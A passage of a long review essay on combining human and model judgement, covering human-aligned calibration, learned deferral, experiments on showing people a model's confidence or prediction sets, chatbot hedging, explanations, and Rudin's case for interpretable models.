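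Their positive result requires that whenever the pooled facts allow a better prediction than a constant guess, one party's facts alone also allow a prediction at least slightly better than that guess. This example violates that condition. When the condition holds, a modest number of rounds can bring the predictions close to the best that a chosen family of formulas, such as linear ones, could achieve with all the facts. Each party must also learn from past outcomes how to correct its estimate after hearing the other's latest one. In the 130-patient table, a doctor who estimates 40%, hears the model's 90% and remembers how such patients turned out would have learned the joint pattern through these exchanges, and would lower the estimate to zero.

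### Confidence that a person can use

To get 122 right, a doctor whose own estimate is 40% has to answer "ill" when the model also gives 40% and "healthy" when it gives 90%. It is hard to imagine a doctor discovering the best rule, or sticking to it even if she knew it.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, therefore assume a user who behaves more naturally. She never becomes less inclined to say yes when either the model's confidence or her own rises and everything else stays the same. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the model is perfectly calibrated, the user's own confidence rises with the true risk, and every user of this kind falls short of the best possible decisions. In the table, her highest possible total is 118, which she reaches by answering "ill" only when both give 90%. To catch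 the 12 ill patients in the bottom row, she would also have to say "ill" in the two rows above it, and her total would drop to 102.

Human-alignment of confidence removes the obstacle. It requires that whenever the model's confidence and the doctor's are both at least as high in one group of patients as in another, the illness rate is also at least as high. The rates in the table violate this badly, since 60% of patients are ill where both give 40%, and none are ill where one of them gives 90%.

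Real data will always contain small violations, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez define a tolerance, α. Confidence is α-aligned if, after setting aside at most a share α/2 of the cases at each level of the user's confidence, the rate never falls by more than α where confidence rises. Some user of the natural kind then loses, compared with the best possible policy, at most

α × [(gain from a correct yes) + 1.5 × (gain from a correct no)],

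where each gain is measured against giving the opposite answer to the same patient. For plain accuracy both gains are 1 and the loss is at most 2.5α, so a tolerance of 2% costs no more than 5 percentage points. If a missed appendicitis is nine times as bad as a needless scan, the limit becomes 10.5α, in units of one needless scan.

Multicalibration can produce alignment if it groups cases by the user's own level of confidence. In the example of the 130 patients, where the doctor gave 40%, the model's 90% should have been zero and its 40% should have been 60%. Where she gave 90%, the model's 90% should have been 100% and its 40% should have been zero. If the software displays these corrected values, the doctor can answer "ill" whenever the displayed value is above 50% and get all 122 right.

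This success is odd because the corrected number already contains the doctor's judgement, so the software has done the combining and she only has to follow it. The method also requires her to state her confidence before she sees the model's, and it needs enough past cases at every level of her confidence, including levels she rarely uses. For the simpler of the two algorithms that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe, the guarantee requires about four times as many cases to halve the tolerance.

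The theory was compared with 15,063 recorded predictions by 471 Americans, who judged paintings, sarcasm, people's incomes and photographs of cities with a model's advice. In all four tasks, the higher the model's confidence, the further people moved towards yes, as the theory assumes. The cities task was the only one in which confidence was nearly aligned, and the only one in which people with advice ranked cases better than the model. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that alignment was the cause. A later experiment with a card game varied alignment directly.

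A user also has to learn which judgement to trust, and alignment makes that quicker. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures learning by regret, the total benefit lost over T cases by not using the best policy from the start. If the user has H levels of confidence and the model has B, any learning method will, in some situations, have regret that grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). Under perfect alignment, a simple procedure keeps regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), however many confidence levels the model has.

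Without alignment, the learner has to consider every pair of confidence values separately, which means 52 pairs if the person has 4 levels and the model has 13. With alignment, it needs only one cut-off on the model's confidence for each of the person's 4 levels, and each new outcome helps to test every possible cut-off at its level. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues replayed data from two earlier experiments, alignment was imperfect throughout, but the procedure still had lower regret than a learner that treated each pair separately in every case except the income task. The learners were algorithms, so we don't know how quickly doctors would learn. Assuming alignment where it fails badly can also give a worse result. On the 130 patients, the procedure would settle at 118 and never reach 122.

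### Deferral as a learned rule

Deferral assigns each case to either the model or the doctor, so nobody has to merge two estimates. The common version gives the doctor the cases where the model is least certain. On the 130 patients, this does as badly as following whichever of the two is more confident. The model is less certain at 40% than at 90%, so it handles the 100 patients at 90% and gets 90 right, while the doctor handles the other 30 and gets 8 right.

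Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat deferral as something to learn from data. The best rule sends a case to the person when the person's expected loss is lower than the model's. If only accuracy matters, that means deferring when

P(person is right | case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | case).

Whether the model should defer depends on the doctor's accuracy as well as the model's uncertainty. On the 30 patients at 40%, the model gets 18 right and the doctor 8, so the model should keep them. On the 100 patients at 90%, the model gets 90 right and the doctor all 100, so the model should hand these patients over, even though it is most confident about them. This gives 118 correct diagnoses in total. No deferral rule can do better here, because deferral can only choose between the two answers, and both the model and the doctor answer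 "healthy" for the 20 patients in the bottom row. The calculation can also include a penalty for using the doctor's time. In this example, handing over the 100 patients is worthwhile only if the penalty for each consultation is less than a tenth of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis.

To learn such a rule, a hospital needs past cases that record the model's inputs, what the patient turned out to have, and the doctor's own answer. The doctor must have answered before seeing any advice, and the cases must include patients whom the rule would later assign to the model. Ordinary hospital records often fail to meet one of these two requirements.

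Mozannar and Sontag also show why it can be a mistake to build the model first and add the deferral rule afterwards. In their illustration, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model is simple enough to fit only one group. A model trained on everyone may fit neither. When engineers train the model and the rule together, the model can fit the smaller group while the rule sends the larger one to the expert. Their method trains both together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer and rewarding it on examples where the expert was right.

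### When the person or the cases change

A learned rule relies on past error rates. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A rule that treats radiologists as equally good all day will send them too many cases late in the morning.

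Mou and colleagues compared a fixed rule with rules that learn how a person's accuracy changes over a session. In image-labelling tests modelled on three real annotators, the adaptive rules raised the accuracy of the whole system by between 0.9 and 3.5 points, with the largest gain for an annotator whose performance fell sharply after the 30th of 50 images. On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, they raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. The researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to tell the methods apart, so the X-ray figures don't show how large the gain would be in a hospital. The system also gets feedback on a person's accuracy only from the cases it sends her, so if it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that she has recovered unless it sends her some as a test. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) simulates a harder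 version of the problem, in which experts drift between perfect accuracy and guessing and are not always available.

The cases can change as well. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports that learned deferral rules performed poorly when blur and noise were added to the images. With one method, lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes made the system defer less, the opposite of what its users would intend.

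Deferral can change the person's accuracy. In the 130-patient example, the best rule sends the doctor 100 patients, 90 of whom are ill. If she gets used to this and answers "ill" for all of them, she gets 90 right instead of 100, and the system's total falls back to 108. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral is likely to produce such lopsided mixes of cases. In a set of chest X-rays where about 3% of the training images showed the rarer condition, three standard rules deferred a tenth of all images but between 38% and 48% of those with that condition.

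They then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People's behaviour did change, but in the other direction. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the galaxies were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people distrust long runs of the same answer, much as students do in a multiple-choice exam, and switch when they shouldn't. The participants were lay people who received no feedback, and radiologists may react differently. Even so, a hospital that estimates its doctors' accuracy on an ordinary mix of patients can't assume that the figure will hold for the mix the rule sends them.

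### What the theory leaves out

Most of these results also assume that the true outcome eventually becomes known, whatever the decision. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, and they leave that case to future work. Outcomes can be missing where they would be most useful. In the bottom row of the table, doctor and model both answer "healthy", so the hospital may send all 20 patients home. Unless the 12 who are ill come back to the same hospital, it will never learn from its records that the best answer for that row was "ill".

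Counting right answers is another simplification, because it treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose again that a missed appendicitis is nine times as bad as a needless scan, so that scanning is worthwhile above a 10% risk. Doctor and model would then each scan all 130 patients, and so would the rules that average their estimates or follow the more confident one, so combining them naively would do no damage. Knowing the joint pattern would still help, because it would spare the 20 healthy patients in the middle rows a scan. The no-free-lunch theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions, and Peng and colleagues say that it does not obviously extend to a choice among several diagnoses.

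The theorems also don't address responsibility. The rule that gets 122 right would treat the 20 patients in the bottom row as ill, although the doctor and the model both judged them healthy. Eight of these patients would be healthy, and a doctor asked to justify treating one of them as ill could cite only a table of past cases.

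## Experiments on showing people the model's confidence

The theorems about combining two judgements assume that the user reads a probability correctly and acts on it consistently. To find out what people do with a confidence value, researchers have mostly paid online participants a few dollars and compared the answers of those who saw the value with the answers of those who didn't.

### Better-placed trust, no better answers

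*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test with 72 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers read eight facts about an American from 1994 census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more. They guessed first, then saw some information from the model, then chose between their own answer and the model's. For half of the workers, this information included how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. A correct final answer earned five cents and a wrong one cost two. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%.

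Showing workers the model's confidence changed when they followed its recommendations. Workers who didn't see the confidence value switched to the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the value switched much more often when it was above 80%, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. Supporters of calibrated recommendations hope for this behaviour, but the final answers were not measurably more accurate. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small gain.

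Zhang and colleagues suspect that the people and the model found the same cases hard. An invented example with the same overall accuracies shows why that would matter. Suppose the model is right in 45 of the 50 cases where it is confident and 30 of the 50 where it isn't, and the worker is right in 38 and 27 of them. If she follows the model when it is confident and otherwise uses her own judgement, she gets 45 + 27 = 72 right, which is worse than the model's 75. If her strengths were reversed, with 27 of the model's confident cases right and 38 of its doubtful ones, the same policy would give 45 + 38 = 83. Doubting the model when its confidence is low helps only if her own answer is more likely to be right. In the experiment, the workers were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence.

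### The card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the property they had singled out in their theorems, that an outcome should never become less likely when the model's or the user's confidence in it rises. They recruited 703 people: 401 played in the main comparison, and 302 supplied data for correcting the model. The researchers excluded 61 of the 401 for odd answers to simple test rounds.

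In each of 24 rounds, the player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The game then picked a card from the pile at random. The player stated how confident they were that it was red, guessed its colour, saw the model's probability of red, and could then revise both answers. Players won a point, worth 12 pence, if their final guess was right and lost a point if it was wrong.

The model was perfectly calibrated by construction. Among the piles to which it gave the same probability of red, such as 62%, half had a higher percentage of red cards and half had a lower one, by equal amounts. The stated probability therefore matched the average across those piles but was slightly off for each one.

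The researchers varied alignment by controlling which 21 cards people saw. In the low-alignment group, the game favoured black cards by four to one when drawing the visible cards if the pile was redder than the model stated, and favoured red cards if the pile was less red. Players therefore tended to be less confident in red when red was more likely than the model stated. A second group had the opposite bias and a third had none. The fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the first, but with realigned confidence values. To produce these, the researchers sorted earlier rounds by the player's confidence (four levels) and the model's (five levels), then replaced the model's number with the actual share of red cards in each combination.

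| Group | Bias in the visible cards | Largest alignment error | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low alignment | Towards the model's estimate | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased away | Away from the model's estimate | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased | None | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Realigned | Towards the model's original estimate | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The alignment error is the largest drop in the share of red cards from one situation to another in which neither the player's confidence nor the model's is lower. Among players whose first guess was wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up choosing the pile's majority colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the low-alignment group. Better calibration cannot explain this difference, because the low-alignment group had a smaller measured calibration error than either better-aligned group.

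Some of that gain may come from the way the game produced misalignment, because the groups differed in how badly the cards misled people as well as in alignment. Under the low-alignment bias, a pile with 42 red cards out of 65 would typically show about 8 reds among the 21 visible cards, so a player could be firmly and understandably wrong. In the unbiased group, most wrong initial judgements came when the pile was nearly even, and such judgements are easier to change.

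The realigned group is a cleaner test, because only the displayed confidence changed. Players in this group gained 2 points, whether they had started wrong or right. The evidence for a gain is strong for those who had started right but weak for those who had started wrong, with odds of only 2.6 to 1. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a finer correction to have a larger effect, which is plausible because theirs removed less than half of the largest alignment error. But the best score that a player of the natural kind could have reached barely differed between the groups, so the limit in the theorems can't explain why people didn't score higher.

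### Deliberately wrong numbers

If people misuse accurate confidence figures, a designer could show them inaccurate ones that lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right 78% to 90% of the time across the tasks, compared with 64% to 73% for individuals. Its confidence was roughly calibrated. In a first round of data, people adjusted their answer after seeing the advice only about half the time.

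The researchers used these data to train a model of human behaviour that predicts whether a person will react to advice and, if so, how far they will move. They then searched for the display that would lead this simulated person to the best final answers, using the rule

displayed log-odds = α × (original log-odds) + β.

This is temperature scaling with an added constant, used here to inflate confidence. When α and β are both 1, for example, a confidence of 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%, while the recommended answer stays the same.

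In the test, 50 new American participants per task saw either the model's original confidence or an inflated version. Inflating the confidence improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, also 50 per task, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three choices, with help from a model that was right 70% of the time. The model's stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the stated confidence matched the model's accuracy, but by only 6.5 points when it was too low and 7.2 when it was too high. Overconfidence led people to accept more wrong advice, and underconfidence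 led them to reject more good advice. Only 26% of people with the overconfident model and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed the mismatch.

The two results are compatible if inflating the model's confidence works mainly by making people follow its advice more often. That helps when the adviser is much better than the person, as it was in all four of Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks. The gains were indeed larger on the two tasks with the most accurate advice. People gain less from following a model more often when it is wrong 30% of the time.

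This evidence counts against displaying a confidence number and assuming that people will give it the right weight. It's much weaker evidence against calibration, because the method started from roughly calibrated advice, and choosing how to distort that advice required data on how often it was right and how people respond to it.

Inflating the model's confidence is also dangerous when one error is worse than the other. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of appendicitis, so the model is 80% confident that he doesn't have it. The same example settings would raise that confidence to 92% and display his risk as 8%. A doctor who orders a scan only when the risk is above 10% would send him home. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that designers could fit the rule to unequal costs, but a display tuned to one doctor's threshold would mislead a doctor who uses a different one.

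Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display, which inflates the model's confidence, can mislead users, and they say the method is not ready for practical use. A doctor who reads 96% when the model's real figure is 90% has false information about her patient, and it would be hard to blame her for relying on it. Telling her about the inflation might remove the benefit. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 new participants whether the model was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on practice questions. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated model now recognised the problem, but they also trusted its answers less and rejected more good advice, and their final accuracy was not significantly better. A hospital that wants doctors to give the model more weight could show them the true figure and openly ask them to do so.

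### Lists of possible answers

A prediction set shows uncertainty by its length, so the user doesn't have to interpret a probability for each answer. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested these sets in a preregistered randomised trial. The main trial had 450 participants, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. The tasks were to name an object photographed from an odd angle and shown for about a fifth of a second, to pick the emotion in a Reddit comment, and to classify a name in a Wikipedia sentence. For each task, one group got no help, one always got the model's three most likely answers, and one got a conformal prediction set, whose length varied. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right answer about equally often, between 92% and 98% of the time depending on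 the task.

People with variable lists were more accurate than people with three-item lists on every task, and more accurate than people without help. On the emotion task, people with variable lists scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for those with three-item lists. Most of the benefit came from cases where the variable list had a single entry. Accuracy fell to 56.9% with a procedure that produced longer lists for the same comments. The variable lists did not consistently make people faster.

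In the trial, people with the model's lists did better than people without them on all three tasks, but they did better than the model alone only on the photographs. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67% of the time, eight percentage points better than people using its lists, and the model also did better on the names task. For some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as batteries and buckets, people with lists tended to do worse than people without them.

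The trial also did not include the most obvious alternative, a single answer with a calibrated confidence value, and Cresswell and colleagues deliberately withheld the model's probabilities and its ranking of the listed answers. A one-item list is close to a confident recommendation, so a plain confidence value might have helped just as much.

A more basic objection, from Hullman and colleagues, is that nobody has defined the best way to use a prediction set. Suppose that half of a doctor's patients with certain symptoms have appendicitis, a third have gastroenteritis and a sixth have a kidney stone, and that the 95% prediction set for one of them contains only gastroenteritis and kidney stone. She could divide the 95% in proportion to her prior beliefs, giving 63% for gastroenteritis and 32% for a kidney stone. She could treat the two as equally likely. Or she could choose the treatment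 whose worst outcome under either diagnosis is least bad. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this last rule is optimal for someone guarding against the worst case. The set alone isn't enough to work out which treatment has the best average result, but calibrated probabilities would be, provided the doctor knows nothing that the model doesn't.

In one image-labelling study that Hullman and colleagues describe, some participants chose an answer and then checked whether it was on the model's list, while others read the list first and considered only the answers on it. A doctor who starts with the list in this way may never think of a disease that the model left out.

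The guarantee is an average across cases, but it is also easy to misread as a statement about a single case. In Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, participants read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the list for that comment. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the 92% may not hold for examples with long lists, where the model is least sure.

### Confidence in words

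Chatbots usually express confidence in phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", or don't express it at all. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to judge how likely language models' answers were to be right, using only the models' written explanations. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People reading the standard explanations did worse, at about 0.59 to 0.60, and on exam questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones.

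The researchers also had the models write versions that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Among responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and more discriminating, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. The participants knew little about the subjects. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income experiment, people were better able to tell when to doubt the model but could not improve on its answers.

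Readers also disagree about how much confidence a phrase expresses. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected 560 answers in seven languages, each with a different expression of confidence written by GPT-5 mini. Between seven and ten native speakers read each answer and gave a lower and an upper bound for how confident the model seemed. The average range was 22 percentage points wide in Italian and 29 in Hindi, and some readers' ranges for the same phrase did not overlap. These figures may understate the disagreement, because the researchers excluded people who read strongly worded answers as doubtful or doubtful ones as confident. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also reports that people's interpretations of the same hedge vary substantially.

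In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether people act on the doubt they recognise in a model's wording. They showed bilingual people hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. There were 45 participants for each of French, German and Japanese, and everyone also did the task in English. Participants relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is ordinary politeness in Japanese. In Terranova and colleagues' study, however, Japanese speakers gave strongly worded answers lower probabilities than speakers of the other languages did.

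Relying on strong wording is risky if strongly worded answers are often wrong. On a separate set of exam questions, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 11% of its strongly worded answers wrong in English and about 15% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues multiply these rates by how often people relied on strong wording, and estimate that a reader would rely on a wrong answer about 7% of the time in English and 12% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, so the estimates may be too high for readers who know something about the subject.

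Asking the chatbot for a number would remove the ambiguity, but the number may be less accurate than the chatbot's wording. Terranova and colleagues compared four sources of confidence on multiple-choice questions. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, then its wording, and last the numbers it stated. A doctor with a 10% threshold needs a number, and the one she can most easily get from a chatbot is the one it states, which was the worst calibrated.

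### What paid volunteers can and cannot show

Online experiments are good at isolating causes. Researchers can assign people at random, hold the model's accuracy fixed and change one number on the screen, which would be hard to do with real patients in a hospital. They can also control the ground truth, as in the card game. When most people in such an experiment fail to notice that a model's stated confidence is ten points too high, there's little reason to expect a busy professional to notice it from a handful of cases.

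The sizes of the effects are harder to generalise to professional work. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included as many low-confidence cases as high-confidence ones, whereas a model in real use may have high confidence in most cases. Participants in the card game and the prediction-set trial learned the right answer after each response, while a doctor may wait weeks or never find out. Sessions were short, so these studies can't show whether people learn to interpret a particular model's confidence over months, or stop looking at it. A wrong answer cost participants a few pence, and errors in either direction cost the same.

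The most important omission is expertise. The main reason for keeping a doctor in the decision is that she may know something the model doesn't, such as that her patient has no appendix, but the volunteers rarely had such knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate it by giving some workers a model that ignored marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling them so. This didn't change how often the workers followed the model or how accurate they were. But the model was right on 83% of ordinary test cases without marital status and 84% with it, so the workers' extra fact was worth about one percentage point of accuracy, far less than a doctor's knowledge can add.

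## Experiments on explanations and on the order of judgement

A list of the reasons for a model's recommendation can show a doctor that the model does not account for her patient's missing appendix. Researchers hoped that such reasons would also help people with no special knowledge, since anyone who sees a bad reason should distrust the answer based on it. They have tested this mostly on online volunteers and students, and in most experiments the reasons did not help people reject the model's errors.

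### Four kinds of reasons

Highlighted features show which parts of the input most influenced the model's answer, such as the temperature and blood count in a patient's record, or words in a text. When a model is too complex to interpret directly, software has to estimate this influence from the model's inputs and outputs. LIME, a common method, makes many small changes to the input, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For an image, the software can blank out one small square at a time, measure how much the model's score changes, and colour the squares that changed it most.

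An explanation can also consist of similar past cases, such as the records and final diagnoses of three earlier patients. It can be a reason written by an expert or a language model. Or it can give the best argument for each of the leading answers, such as appendicitis and gastroenteritis.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Early experiments seemed to favour explanations, because people who saw them made better decisions than people working alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the model alone would have done better still in the experiments they reviewed. In one, people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, people who saw the model's advice with explanations 75%, and the model 87%. When the model is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy,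 as inflated confidence values did.

Bansal and colleagues chose questions that people and the model answered about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 per group passed the screening. The workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and confidence value, and some groups also saw an explanation.

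On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the model 84%, and people who saw the model's recommendation and confidence value 89%, which is synergy. People who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. No explanation did significantly better than the confidence value alone on any task, even when a researcher had chosen the highlighted phrases or written the reasons by hand. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, people with highlights did better than the confidence-only group even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the model's mistakes there were so obvious that people learned to discount its advice.

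One version of the display added an argument for the other answer only when the model's confidence was below about 89%. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not measurably improve. The model was right on 18 of the 25 reviews below that cut-off, so a general reluctance to agree could easily lead people to reject as many correct recommendations as incorrect ones.

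### Explanations that make checking cheap

Fok (2023) proposes in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them check the answer with less effort than working it out. For example, if a model answers only "yes" when asked whether a maze has a way through, the person has to either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the model also draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

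Even a poor model is useful to someone who can always tell whether its answer is right. In an example from Fok, a person who can name the object in 80% of photographs works with a model that is right 10% of the time. If she accepts the model's answer whenever it is right and otherwise answers for herself, she gets 10% + (90% × 80%) = 82% right.

Most explanations don't let a person check the answer without redoing the task. A model might judge a film review to be positive and highlight its opening praise for the special effects. If the review ends by calling the film terrible, a reader can discover this only by reading the whole text, which was the original task. The same kind of highlighting works well for a factual question. If the answer is that Einstein was born in Ulm, and the highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia gives Ulm as his birthplace, the reader has confirmed the answer.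 A bad reason doesn't prove the answer wrong, so the person still has to work it out. For predictions such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, nothing available when the prediction is made could confirm the answer.

Fok sorts 29 experimental results by whether the explanation let people check the recommendation. All five results where it did, including those from mazes and trivia questions, showed synergy. Only three of the other 24 showed synergy, and in those three, people did as well when given only a recommendation and a confidence value. One of the three used similar past cases to help people classify images. The pattern is striking, but Fok classified the results after they were published, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would be.

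Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the role of effort. In five experiments, 731 people judged which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated model whose accuracy was usually 80%. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people accepted wrong answers less often when they saw the model's route drawn on the maze than when they saw only its recommendation. In smaller mazes, the drawn route made little difference. Giving the route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help at any size, presumably because matching the words to the maze took too much work. None of the 15 people who saw a version where the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also made people accept wrong advice less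 often.

The reward result suggests that people skip the check partly because they gain too little from it. A doctor has stronger reasons to check than an online worker, but less time. The mazes also made explanations unusually useful for detecting errors. Whenever the model was wrong, its route visibly crossed a wall, so the explanation always contained evidence that the answer was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately designed the mazes this way, but a list of the symptoms behind a wrong diagnosis may contain no visible mistake.

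### Written reasons from language models

Language models can produce a fluent reason for almost any answer, right or wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested the effect of explanations in three studies of university students. In one, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the model's answer, then saw either a written reason or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

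A larger study gave 100 students similar puzzles, chosen so that the model was right on six out of ten. Students without help got 25% right, and the groups with help got between 54% and 61%, with no significant difference between kinds of help. Students who read a language model's reasons corrected only 16% of its wrong answers, compared with 38% for those who saw the model's probability for each option. That difference just missed statistical significance, and the two groups received advice from different models, so the reasons may not have caused it.

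On LSAT logic questions, the written reasons worked much better. Each group had 20 students, and the model, ChatGPT-5, again answered 60% of the questions correctly.

| What students saw with the recommendation | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| Expert's written reasons | 68% | 36% | 56% |
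| Language model's written reasons | 89% | 48% | 73% |

Supporters of explanations hoped for this result, since the students both accepted more of the model's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also the only group to score above the model's 60%. No group answered these questions without the model, so the result doesn't prove synergy. Even these students left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

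Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal argument better than a visual pattern, because a reader has to translate a description of a pattern back into shapes. That fits the checking argument. But Fok had classed the written reasons for LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as explanations that do not allow checking. If researchers can tell only after an experiment which explanations allow checking, the theory isn't much use to a hospital choosing a display. The two tasks also used different models, and on the logic questions the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why the probabilities helped so little. Cohen and colleagues conclude that different tasks call for different support, and they don't claim to know which of these differences mattered.

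A written reason can also be wrong when the answer is right, or valid when the answer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues cite Spitzer and colleagues (2025) and Stringham and colleagues (2025) for the concern that fluent but incorrect reasons hide a model's errors. The puzzle results from Cohen and colleagues are consistent with this concern but are weak evidence for it, because students who could solve only a quarter of the puzzles alone were unlikely to correct many of the model's mistakes, whatever they read.

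### Models simple enough to read

If explanations of complex models are unreliable, a hospital or court could use a model that needs none. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) takes this position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation produced by separate software must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

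Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The company keeps its formula secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about equally accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

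Anyone who reads these rules can see that they ignore how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores it too, according to Rudin, and many judges may not know they have to allow for it themselves. COMPAS also needs more than 130 answers about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin finds that simple and complex models usually perform about the same on tables of meaningful facts, such as age and blood count. For such data, she calls the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate a myth. She accepts that complex networks have a large advantage with images, though she thinks designers can make parts of those networks readable too. Building a good readable model takes more work, which she considers worthwhile when lives or liberty are at stake. She proposes that the law could forbid an unreadable model for certain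 high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs as well, or at least require its sellers to report how accurate a readable one would be.

The most direct evidence against her position concerns the people who use such models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. All participants saw the same facts about each flat and, with one exception, the same predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, which in its simplest version used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms. People who saw this simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who saw no formula.

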